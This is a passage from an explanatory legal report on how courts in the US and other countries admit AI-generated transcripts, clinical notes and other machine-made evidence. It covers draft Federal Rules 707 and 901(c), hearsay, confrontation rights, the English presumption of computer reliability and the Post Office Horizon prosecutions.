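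This reasoning fits an ambient scribe poorly, because a scribe restates a conversation, whereas Google Earth turned coordinates into a point on a map and the storm software worked mainly from measurements. internetcases suggests that the key question is how closely the output depends on human assertions, so a person's claims remain that person's statements after software has reworded them. *Authenticity on Trial*, a note by the law firm Kilpatrick, similarly argues that the traditional rule suits systems that passively record or measure, and that generative AI exposes a gap.

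A machine-generated transcript resembles an interpreter's work. Some federal courts treat an interpreter as a conduit, so the translated words count as the speaker's own. In *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), the court considered who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to mislead, how skilled the interpreter was, and whether later events were consistent with the translation. A judge could ask nearly the same questions about transcription software.

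In the autumn of 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Tampa rejected an AI-assisted translation of a text message after a contract trial. According to *Magistrate Judge* (2026), a notice from Mealey's, the exhibit could not be authenticated because the translator had relied on AI and had sent the message himself. The ruling is weak evidence that courts distrust AI translation itself, because a translator with a stake in the case who had not used AI would have raised the same worry about motive.

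In *United States v. Smith*, decided in Michigan in June 2026, the defendant asked the court to exclude statements he had made to detectives. Police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, and an AI transcript of the interview quoted him as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn’t Impact Court Ruling* (2026) reports that Judge Terrence Berg listened to the audio, heard "Do I need to have an attorney here?" and ruled that this was not a clear request. No court reporter had checked the transcript, which the government had supplied only to help people follow the recording. Without the recording, the judge would have had to choose between the transcript and the detectives' memories.

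The interpreter comparison doesn't work for summaries. Nobody at the visit said that the woman was taking her blood thinner. If the line came from her medication list, it repeats an older entry by another clinician, which adds a layer of hearsay. If the model invented it, no person asserted it, and the hearsay rule, as courts now read it, doesn't apply to the software's words. So an invented line in an unsigned draft could face less scrutiny than a nurse's honest mistake.

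The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, according to the abstract of his forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). At present, he writes, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Under his proposal, such testimony would be hearsay, and the existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit.

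One objection is that the hearsay exceptions were designed for people. The Haub Advocacy Blog gives the example of the excited utterance, which courts admit because a startled person has little time to invent a story, whereas an AI system cannot be startled. The objection is good for some exceptions but weaker for clinical notes, because the business records exception depends on an organisation's routine, not a speaker's state of mind.

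### Medical statements, business records and public records

A doctor who signs off on the record makes the proponent's task easier, because he adopts the software's wording as his own statement and the ordinary hearsay exceptions apply. How they apply depends on who offers the record and what it is offered to prove.

| Item offered | Purpose | Treatment under the hearsay rules |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note, by the clinic | To prove she was taking the drug | Hearsay; the clinic needs the business records exception |
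| Transcript, by the patient | To prove she had stopped | Hearsay; the exception for medical statements should cover her words |
| Transcript, by the patient | To prove she told the doctor | Not hearsay, because it matters only that she said it |
| Signed note, by the patient | To prove what the doctor prescribed | Not hearsay if the doctor is the clinic's employee and the note concerns his work |

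The exception for medical statements, Rule 803(4), covers a statement made for diagnosis or treatment that describes medical history, symptoms or their cause. It rests on the assumption that patients have good reason to tell their doctors the truth. The woman's remark fits the exception almost perfectly, but the exception does not cover the doctor's conclusions or a line attributed to her that she never said.

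For the note itself, the clinic would rely on Rule 803(6). *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (Thomson Reuters, 2018) requires that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time. The clinic must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must be its regular practice. If the doctor who attended the visit signed the note that afternoon, the note meets these requirements without much trouble. An unsigned draft is harder to get admitted because the software has no knowledge in the ordinary sense, but the clinic could argue that the doctor and patient supplied the information by talking.

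The woman could still keep the note out by showing that its source, or the way the clinic prepared it, makes it untrustworthy. She might show that the doctor signed the draft a few seconds after opening it, that the pharmacy had no recent refill on file, or that independent testing had found frequent medication errors in the same product. Audits of AI scribes could matter most here, but general error rates alone would probably not be enough, because most notes in most audits contain no serious error and a judge may well leave the dispute to the jury.

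If the doctor has forgotten the visit by trial, the clinic might instead use Rule 803(5), for recorded recollections. According to the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, the witness must once have known about the matter and must have made or adopted the record while it was fresh in his memory, and the record must accurately reflect what he knew. Signing off on the note counts as adopting it. The last condition is the difficult one, because a doctor who skimmed a draft and remembers nothing has little basis for swearing that it matched what he knew. Even if he can, the clinic may only read the note aloud to the jury and cannot submit it as an exhibit.

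Records from a public hospital or police department may also qualify as public records under Rule 803(8). This exception covers matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report. In criminal cases it excludes matters that law enforcement officers observed, so prosecutors cannot use it to introduce an AI-drafted arrest report in place of the officer's testimony. In a civil lawsuit over the same arrest, the exception could cover the officer's observations, but a bystander's statements in the report would need a separate hearsay exception.

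### The right to confront witnesses

In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors cannot use an absent person's "testimonial" statement, roughly one made to create evidence, unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. The rule covers a witness's account to a detective but usually not a note that a doctor wrote to treat a patient. It should still apply if the witness's account is run through a language model, because the witness is still the person making the accusation.

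In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not present an absent laboratory analyst's testimonial findings to the jury as the basis for his opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without disclosing them, and the Advisory Committee reports that most do not allow it. Under the majority view, an expert opinion based on an AI summary of police interviews could be challenged even if the jury never saw the summary.

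When software alone produced the disputed words, the accused has no person to confront about them. In *Machine Testimony*, Roth calls the law's treatment of machine output incoherent because courts classify it variously as hearsay, physical evidence or a method behind an expert's opinion. In a later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she argues that litigants have too few ways to test sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including machines, animals and absent human speakers.

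The Advisory Committee's note to draft Rule 707 suggests some substitutes for cross-examination. An opponent could present test data or point to inconsistencies in the system's own output, much as a lawyer would use a witness's earlier inconsistent statement. With an ambient scribe or a police report tool, the obvious test is to run the same recording through the software again and show the jury how the two drafts differ. A defence lawyer can do this only if someone has kept the recording and the first draft.

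## Should AI output offered without an expert meet the test set for experts?

When an expert witness relies on AI, a federal judge has to check that the AI's method is reliable. If a party offers the same output without an expert, the judge may have no clear duty to check it. The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. The committee published a version in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026, but the rule has not taken effect and may never. Even if it does, it probably won't cover most transcripts and clinical notes, which mainly repeat what people said.

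### What happens without an expert

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge can settle this before trial at a Daubert hearing, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case.

Courts have already rejected expert opinions that relied on AI when the expert could not explain or justify its use. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included two such cases in the papers for its May meeting. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York trust dispute, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to check his damages calculation. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources Copilot had used. The court entered the same prompt several times, got a different figure each time, and found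 the expert's calculations untrustworthy. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a Delaware patent case, a damages expert scored eight patents with two commercial tools. He could not explain how one of them calculated its scores. He understood the other, an AI product, but had given its factors equal weight without a good reason. The judge excluded his testimony.

A party could avoid Rule 702's reliability test by offering AI output without an expert. It could authenticate the output with a Rule 902(13) certificate, or call the employee who ran the program. The committee's example is a facial recognition match presented by someone who ran the software but knows nothing about how it finds matches. That witness gives no expert opinion, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Capra, the committee's reporter, argues that a party who does not call an expert should have to prove the same things about the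 AI as a party who does. The argument is persuasive, because otherwise the parties with the least proof of reliability would gain the most from not calling an expert.

### The two versions of Rule 707

In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a draft rule, and the Standing Committee agreed. Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The Advisory Committee then rewrote the draft.

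| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it | The product of "artificial intelligence", with the same condition |
| Definition | None | A machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set |
| Test | The four conditions of Rule 702, by cross-reference | The same four conditions, written out |
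| Expert | No requirement | "Ordinarily" needed to show the judge that the system is reliable |
| Notice | No requirement in the text | Reasonable notice to the other side |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

The committee considered two alternatives to "ordinarily". One would always have required an expert to establish reliability. The other would also have required the expert to testify before the jury, which would have made Rule 707 almost identical to Rule 702. The redraft instead allows other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate, in exceptional circumstances.

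Under the redraft, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial without ever testifying to the jury. Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who wrote *Machine Testimony*, told the committee that she understood the wording to allow an expert's written statement. The jury could then see the AI's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine about it. The committee's note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. A tentative version from November 2025 would also have warned them not to assume it was unreliable, but the committee dropped that warning. It also strengthened its language on experts, from expecting in November that the test would be "sometimes impossible" to meet without one to saying "ordinarily" by May.

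### Records the system keeps or deletes

The redraft's note lists factors for judges to consider. For anyone running an ambient scribe or a police report tool, the most important is "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Judges would also consider whether the training data suits the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators can get access to it.

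Reproducing an output can mean running the system again to see whether it gives the same answer, or working back from the answer to the material behind it. Language models often fail the repeat test, as *Weber* showed, because they can word an answer differently each time. The vendor may also have replaced the model by the time of trial. Working back to the source is more useful for a disputed record, but it requires the recording, the draft and a note of the software version. OLVG deletes its audio after a week, so it would have little to show a judge. A police department using Draft One would have the body-camera video but not the software's first draft.

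These records matter more when nobody can explain how a system reached its result. The note says judges should exclude such output in most cases, unless an expert can describe how the developer trained the system and validation studies show a low error rate. An article by Rewald and Simon in the committee's papers proposes an "explainable-enough" standard for AI too complex to explain fully. The standard would rely on an audit trail that makes the method as reproducible as the technology allows. Capra suggested that the committee consider it.

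However, this pressure to keep records comes only from the committee note, and such notes guide judges without binding them. The rule itself would not require anyone to keep records. A clinic that deletes its recordings would be at a disadvantage only if it later offered an AI conclusion in court, and few clinics consider that when deciding how long to keep recordings.

### Transcripts, translations and clinical notes

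The new definition of AI is broad enough to cover speech recognition. But the rule would apply only to output that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. So it would cover a speech recognition transcript only if a person who did the same job would have to qualify as an expert.

Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, said the redraft was not meant for faxes, emails or data extracted from a phone. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, agreed that a plain copy of a phone's data made with Cellebrite, a forensic tool, may need no expert. But if someone uses an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships in that copy, she said, the result is an opinion and needs a stricter test. Roth gave the example of software that picks out a person's key contacts.

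A transcript of a clear recording is probably exempt, since anyone who listens carefully can type one. There is a better case for applying the rule when software does an expert's job, such as transcribing audio so poor that the parties would normally call a specialist, or matching a voice to a named suspect.

Translation is the most likely of the three to fall under the rule. Federal Rule 604 requires interpreters to be qualified, and a juror who does not speak the language cannot check the translation. A party offering an AI translation on its own might therefore need someone who can vouch for the system or, more simply, a human translator.

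Clinical notes mix factual statements with medical opinions. In the invented example, the note falsely lists the woman as taking her blood thinner. A witness would need no expertise to repeat that statement, so Rule 707 would probably not apply. If the software also wrote that missed doses caused her stroke, that would be a medical opinion, and the rule should cover it in an unsigned draft. Once the doctor had signed the note, the clinic would say the opinion was his. The rule's text doesn't address a person who adopts the software's conclusion, and a judge would have to decide whether a doctor who signed within seconds had formed an opinion at all.

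It seems sensible not to require an expert hearing over every AI note. Most US hospitals now use ambient documentation, and such hearings would cost more than many lawsuits are worth. But Rule 707 would do almost nothing about wrong or missing facts, the errors that audits of AI scribes found most often.

### Is the rule necessary?

The Justice Department opposes Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert was still hypothetical. Judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She also worried about familiar forensic tools that combine AI with other technology, and said the exemption for facts that need no proof was too subjective to protect them. Other critics called the first draft premature or warned that it would cause too much litigation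 over side issues, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

Public defenders dispute the facts. Owens said her colleagues were already seeing this kind of evidence. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association among the many commenters who agreed, especially about criminal cases. Capra's memorandum for the May meeting describes a civil suit over a facial recognition match made by untrained officers, using a database that consisted largely of people of colour with traffic tickets. The suit shows that police act on such matches, but because it was about police training, it does not show that courts admit them without an expert.

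Published opinions cannot settle the disagreement, because a defence lawyer who does not realise that a chart came from an AI system will not object, and no judge will write an opinion about it. The Justice Department has an interest in the outcome, since prosecutors would have to meet the new test more often than anyone else.

Critics also argue that the rule would make things worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the August text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that it would allow AI output into court without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about current law, but the critics had a point, because the rule might prompt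 lawyers to offer AI output alone when they had never thought of doing so. The word "ordinarily" in the redraft removes most of that risk.

Trial lawyers objected mainly to the rule's breadth. The American Association for Justice, whose members mostly represent plaintiffs, called the published version overly broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Roth had suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. Her phrase may be better than the committee's new definition because it describes the output that causes concern, so it would not need revising whenever the technology changed. It would also make clear that the rule does not cover ordinary transcripts.

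Some commenters wanted a test for AI evidence separate from the one for experts. Capra opposed this because courts would then apply one standard to AI output when an expert relied on it and another when a party offered the same output without an expert.

### Draft Rule 901(c) and alleged fakes

Rule 707 covers output that everyone agrees came from AI. Draft Rule 901(c) covers items that one side says are genuine and the other says are deepfakes. Suppose the clinic produces a recording in which the woman says she is taking her blood thinner, and she claims that someone cloned her voice. At present, the clinic could probably get the recording admitted by having the doctor testify that he recognises her voice.

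Under the draft, she would first need enough evidence, not just an accusation, for a reasonable person to find that the recording was fake. If she had it, the clinic would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic, and the doctor's testimony would usually not be enough. She would also have to give notice before trial, unless the judge excused her.

An AI-written note would not normally trigger this rule. The draft defines generative AI to include software that creates text, but Capra explained that the rule does not apply when a party openly offers material as AI-made.

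Committee members disagreed about how hard it would be to challenge an item. Furman thought a defendant might do so fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Shapiro asked how anyone could do so if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there are other clues, such as where a file came from and what surrounds it on a device. Both concerns could be justified, since a dishonest defendant might easily swear a false statement while an honest one has no forensic evidence to offer.

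The committee had asked the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to find out how often judges face these claims. The results came out on March 25, 2026, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*. About 45% of federal trial judges replied, and 15 of the 931 respondents (1.6%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Of the others, 82% said they would want some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority favoured changing the rules.

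This low figure was one reason the committee decided to wait. Several members also argued that courts have always dealt with forgeries and that offering a fake is already a crime. But the survey counted challenges, so it would miss a fake that nobody suspected. One respondent described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after fabricated audio or video led to another person's indictment. The issue came up only at sentencing. Furman also noted that fakes may appear more often in state courts, which the survey did not cover, for example in family cases.

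Capra cited two rulings that the draft would have changed. A New York appeals court excluded an alleged deepfake video for insufficient authentication, and a dissenting judge complained that the court was making the proponent prove the video was not fake. Under the draft, the opponent would have had to produce evidence first. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. The draft would have required stronger proof from the proponent.

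### The Boston meeting and after

In May the committee put off both rules and planned a small conference for its autumn meeting. In the morning, AI specialists would discuss the technology and the right terminology, and then lawyers would describe what they saw in court. The committee would discuss the drafts in the afternoon. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, asked the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to examine whether either rule was necessary.

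The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026. The next day, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Meta had both warned about fake evidence. Capra had told the committee in May that even the companies building these tools could not reliably detect their output. That difficulty supports giving judges a stronger role, but it also suggests that judges might be no better than juries at spotting fakes.

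Law360 attributes the project's stall to the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules will probably give its own account in January, because it reported on its November 2025 meeting in the papers for its parent body's January session.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Even if the committee revived the rule with a new draft in August 2027 and followed the timetable for Rule 104, the rule would take effect on December 1, 2029 at the earliest.

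### Utah and Louisiana

Utah has already adopted its own Rule 707. The Utah Legislature's *Joint Resolution Amending Rules of Evidence to Address Machine-Generated Evidence* (2026) passed by the two-thirds vote that the state constitution requires. The rule took effect on March 6, 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

Utah's rule resembles the August 2025 federal text. It has the same four conditions, and it neither presumes that an expert is necessary nor requires notice. But it does define its terms. Machine-generated evidence comes from a system that processes data autonomously to produce an inference, prediction, classification or conclusion. Simple scientific instruments, which measure something directly and report it, are exempt. The distinction is still unclear, because an automatic blood pressure cuff calculates its readings from vibrations in the artery.

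Utah's wording may also reach further than the federal draft. The federal test is whether Rule 702 would apply if a witness testified to the content, while Utah's is whether it would apply if an expert did. A party opposing the evidence could argue that Utah's version covers anything an expert might say, including a contested transcript. Courts may well read the two the same way, but someone is likely to try the argument, since police in Utah already use AI to write reports.

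Utah's legislature acted before the court committee responsible for the state's evidence rules. According to Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026), the committee had put off any AI changes until the federal rules were ready, as most of the judges it surveyed had suggested. In April it voted to ask the state supreme court what to do about the new rule, which mostly repeats Utah's Rule 702 and departs from the court's drafting conventions.

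Louisiana instead put the duty on lawyers, who must use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. The law took effect on August 1, 2025, and was the first statewide framework for AI-generated evidence, according to the law firm Jones Walker. According to Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom*, the law leaves courts to define "reasonable diligence", and a lawyer who breaks the rule risks contempt of court and professional discipline. The rule could deter a lawyer from offering a cloned voice, but it would do little about errors in an AI-written note.

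## How do courts outside the United States treat computer-made records?

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. In India, by contrast, a party offering an electronic record must file a certificate about the computer that made it. Canadian law treats a record differently depending on whose computer it was, and Australian law favours records that a business kept in the ordinary way. Lawmakers designed all of these rules for machines that either work or break down, but an ambient scribe can work as its maker intended and still write that a patient is taking a drug she has stopped.

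### England and Wales: from proof to presumption

Until 2000, a party offering a computer-produced document in an English criminal case had to prove that statements in it were admissible. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old test, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The party had to show that the computer "was operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

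In practice the test was fairly easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective testify that the shop's tills and central computer were working, and held that the prosecution did not need a computer expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69. It had concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", the Law Gazette reports. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, had also wanted the repeal, because cases could fail on the section's technical requirements. Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, and a common law presumption replaced the section.

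Under the presumption, a prosecutor can offer a computer's figures without proving anything about the computer. If the defence shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecutor must then prove that it was. The ministry summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

### The Post Office prosecutions

Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts relied on its figures to convict more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the Law Gazette.

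To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster had to find a fault in her accuser's system. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says the subpostmasters had neither the computing nor the forensic accounting skills to do this, and calls rebuttal "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive". Jo Hamilton, whose conviction was overturned, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working.

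It is less clear how far the presumption caused the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a website devoted to the affair, says that to its author's knowledge nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. The presumption may still have mattered, because a prosecutor who does not have to prove that a computer worked has no reason to mention the rule. But at Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence did challenge Horizon with its own expert. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution, and the jury convicted her. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including hers, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's faults. A duty to prove that the system worked would have helped the accused only if the Post Office had also been forced to disclose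 what it knew.

Capture, the faulty program that some branches used before Horizon, gives another reason to doubt that section 69 would have prevented the scandal. Any prosecution that relied on Capture before 2000 went ahead while section 69 was still law. Lord Beamish described the program in a House of Lords debate in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The first Capture conviction was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

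### The call for evidence and what followed

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, "including Artificial Intelligence and algorithms", but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones. It warned that if Parliament simply restored section 69, the section could now apply to every email chain and social media post in a criminal case. The call closed in April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses.

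Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back. *Victims and Courts Bill*, a page by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported the change and argued that AI and deepfakes made it more important. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal and returned in March with a better one. It would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought no challenge could reasonably succeed, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that the evidence was reliable. This would have removed the presumption without giving prosecutors anything extra to prove in routine cases. Chakrabarti withdrew this version too, after the minister indicated a preference for acting through court rules.

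Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the change, read out parts of a letter from the minister comparing other countries. The minister wrote that digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that systems in Germany must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output. Lord Arbuthnot added that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' procedural rules, was more worried about the effects of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences." The committee approved draft rules on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. According to its agenda, the drafts are meant to encourage compliance with conditions already in the hearsay statute, so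 they would leave the presumption standing. The committee probably could not abolish the presumption anyway, since in June it agreed, on a separate question, that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on October 5 and did not change the part on hearsay.

In the March debate, Baroness Kidron raised the hardest practical question, which was how someone harmed by a computer error can make her case without access to the system. Misra's trial showed that a rule letting the defence challenge the evidence does not solve this problem.

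### Does the presumption cover AI?

The presumption has no exemption for AI. The ministry's proposed reform would cover AI, and one of the ministry's examples is close to an ambient scribe: automated reports based on patient interactions that hospital staff enter into handheld devices. The reform would not cover a scribe's audio recording, because a device merely captured it. A transcript is harder to classify, because a person spoke the words but software determined what they were. It probably counts as generated evidence.

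The court presumes that the computer was operating properly, but a computer can operate properly and still produce a false record. Suppose a patient says "I'm not taking the blood thinner" and an AI scribe drops the "not". The speech recognition software has picked the most probable words, as designed, so the defence can find no malfunction and the presumption stands. Section 69 had the same weakness because it also depended on whether the computer was operating properly.

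Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, argued that both the old section and the presumption are out of date for AI. They want software developers and the prosecution to carry the burden of proving reliability, and prosecutors to acknowledge that a probabilistic tool's errors can be important evidence for the accused. The second proposal may be more useful for transcripts, because probabilistic software makes errors even when it is working normally.

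In English law, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 covers statements made "otherwise than by a person". If such a statement depends for its accuracy on information a person supplied, neither the prosecution nor the defence can use it without proving "that the information was accurate". This rule suits an accounting program, where a clerk may type the wrong figure, but it does little about an AI scribe, which can receive the patient's words perfectly and then record them incorrectly.

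### India's certificate and hash

India replaced its 1872 evidence law with the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, in force since July 2024. Section 63 makes a printout or copy of an electronic record admissible without the original if it meets certain conditions. One is that the computer "was operating properly" during the relevant period, or that any fault did not affect the record. Another is that the information in the record "reproduces or is derived from" information that someone fed into the computer in the ordinary course of its use.

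India's conditions for admitting computer-made records come from a section of England's Civil Evidence Act 1968, which Parliament repealed in 1995. India kept the conditions and added paperwork requirements. A certificate must accompany the record each time a party submits it. The person in charge of the computer, or of the activity it served, fills in the first part, and an expert fills in the second. The form requires a hash value and the name of the algorithm that produced it.

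Both signatories need only certify to the best of their knowledge and belief. A clinic manager can honestly certify that the scribe was working on the day of the visit without knowing how often it gets drug names wrong. The expert's hash would match even if the scribe had left a "not" out of the transcript.

The expert's signature may be the larger obstacle. *Unseen Burden Of Electronic Evidence* (Makhija and Sharma, 2026) connects expert certification with section 79A of the Information Technology Act, under which the government designates official examiners of electronic evidence. If courts required one of these examiners to sign, a patient with a modest claim could struggle to get the certificate.

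The condition that information be "derived from" what went into the computer might do more to exclude false AI text. A line the language model invented does not derive from anything anyone entered, so an opponent could argue that section 63 does not cover it. That argument would fail for the line in the blood thinner example if the line came from the patient's medication list. Jicho and Chatterjee (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Witness*, describe AI output as a separate category that resembles testimony. The certificate, with its questions about devices and files, was not written to test that kind of evidence.

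### Canada and Australia: whose computer was it?

Section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act requires "evidence capable of supporting a finding" that an electronic document is what its proponent claims, which is almost the American test. Section 31.2 adds that, to use the document in place of an original, the proponent must generally prove "the integrity of the electronic documents system" that recorded or stored it.

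Section 31.3 gives three ways to prove integrity "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". The proponent can offer evidence that the computer was operating properly, show that its opponent recorded or stored the document, or show that someone who is not a party to the case did so in the ordinary course of business and not under the proponent's control. A company relying on its own system therefore has to produce some evidence about the system, while a person using the company's records against it does not. Under this rule, the Post Office would have had to produce such evidence, although a witness who swore that Horizon worked might have been enough.

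The federal Act governs criminal prosecutions, and provincial law governs most civil suits. Ontario's Evidence Act has very similar presumptions.

Australia's Evidence Act 1995 focuses on a device's results rather than its faults. Under section 146, when a party says that a device produced a particular outcome, the court presumes that it did if the court could reasonably find that the device, properly used, "ordinarily produces that outcome". The opponent can defeat the presumption with "evidence sufficient to raise doubt" about it. This wording suits AI better than the others because the court has to consider how often the software gets things right. However, it was written with simple equipment in mind, and the Act's example is a photocopier.

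The Australian test is even easier to meet for business records. Under section 147, if a document belongs to a business's records and the business used the device for its purposes, the court presumes that the device produced the claimed outcome, without asking what the device ordinarily does. The section excludes the contents of documents made for court proceedings or in connection with a criminal investigation. The presumption could therefore cover a clinic's AI transcript but not a police officer's AI-drafted arrest report. Horizon's daily accounts would probably have counted as business records, so this exclusion would not have protected the subpostmasters.

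### The blood thinner transcript

Suppose the clinic's transcript survives and the woman offers it in her lawsuit to prove she told the doctor she had stopped the drug.

| Court | What she must show about the transcript | Compared with a US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Her own testimony that it matches the visit is enough | |
| England and Wales | Usually nothing, unless the clinic disputes its authenticity | Easier |
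| India | A two-part certificate with a hash value | Harder |
| Canada (Ontario) | That it is the transcript of her visit and that the clinic recorded or stored it | Much the same |
| Australia | That it is part of the clinic's business records | Similar, but the court also presumes the software got it right |

English civil courts admit computer-made records most easily because they no longer exclude evidence for being hearsay, and a party that receives a document in the exchange of evidence must give notice if it wants the other side to prove the document is authentic. The judge would consider arguments about the software's accuracy when deciding how much weight to give an AI transcript.

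The Indian result differs most from the American one. The woman does not run the clinic's computer, so she would need a certificate from someone at the clinic she is suing. In *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar* (2020), decided under the previous Act, India's Supreme Court said that a party who has asked for a certificate and not received one can ask the judge to order its production. She could still testify to what she said at the visit, but she would have only her word against the signed note.

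If the clinic offers the signed note instead, the computer rules matter less everywhere, because the doctor adopted the text and can be questioned about it. Under Canada's rule, the clinic would still have to show that its own records system was sound. It would meet that requirement because the system accurately stored the false line.

The English position changes if the woman dies and the state prosecutes the doctor. The hearsay rules then apply, and prosecutors would have to give notice of the transcript. Under *The Criminal Procedure Rules*, if the defence does not object, the court must treat the transcript as admissible by agreement. If the defence objects, the judge would have to decide whether the transcript is the dead woman's own statement, which the 2003 Act admits when a witness has died, or the software's account of it. If it is the software's account, the prosecution might have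 to prove that what she told the doctor was accurate, though the court would still presume that the scribe was working.

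## Can a transcript or summary replace the recording it came from?

If the parties disagree about what is on a recording, a US federal court will usually want the recording itself, if it still exists. If it is gone, the court can accept a transcript, a summary or a witness's memory instead, unless the party offering the substitute destroyed the recording in bad faith. Whoever holds the recording therefore has considerable control over what can be used as proof. The main limit on that control is the duty to preserve evidence, which often begins only after an automatic system has deleted the audio.

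### The best evidence rule

Under the best evidence rule, a party who wants to prove what a recording contains normally has to produce the original (Rule 1002, as printed in the University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs*). Rule 1001 defines a duplicate as a copy made by a mechanical, electronic or similar process that accurately reproduces the original, so an exact copy of a clinic's audio file qualifies. Under Rule 1003, a duplicate is as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to admit the duplicate.

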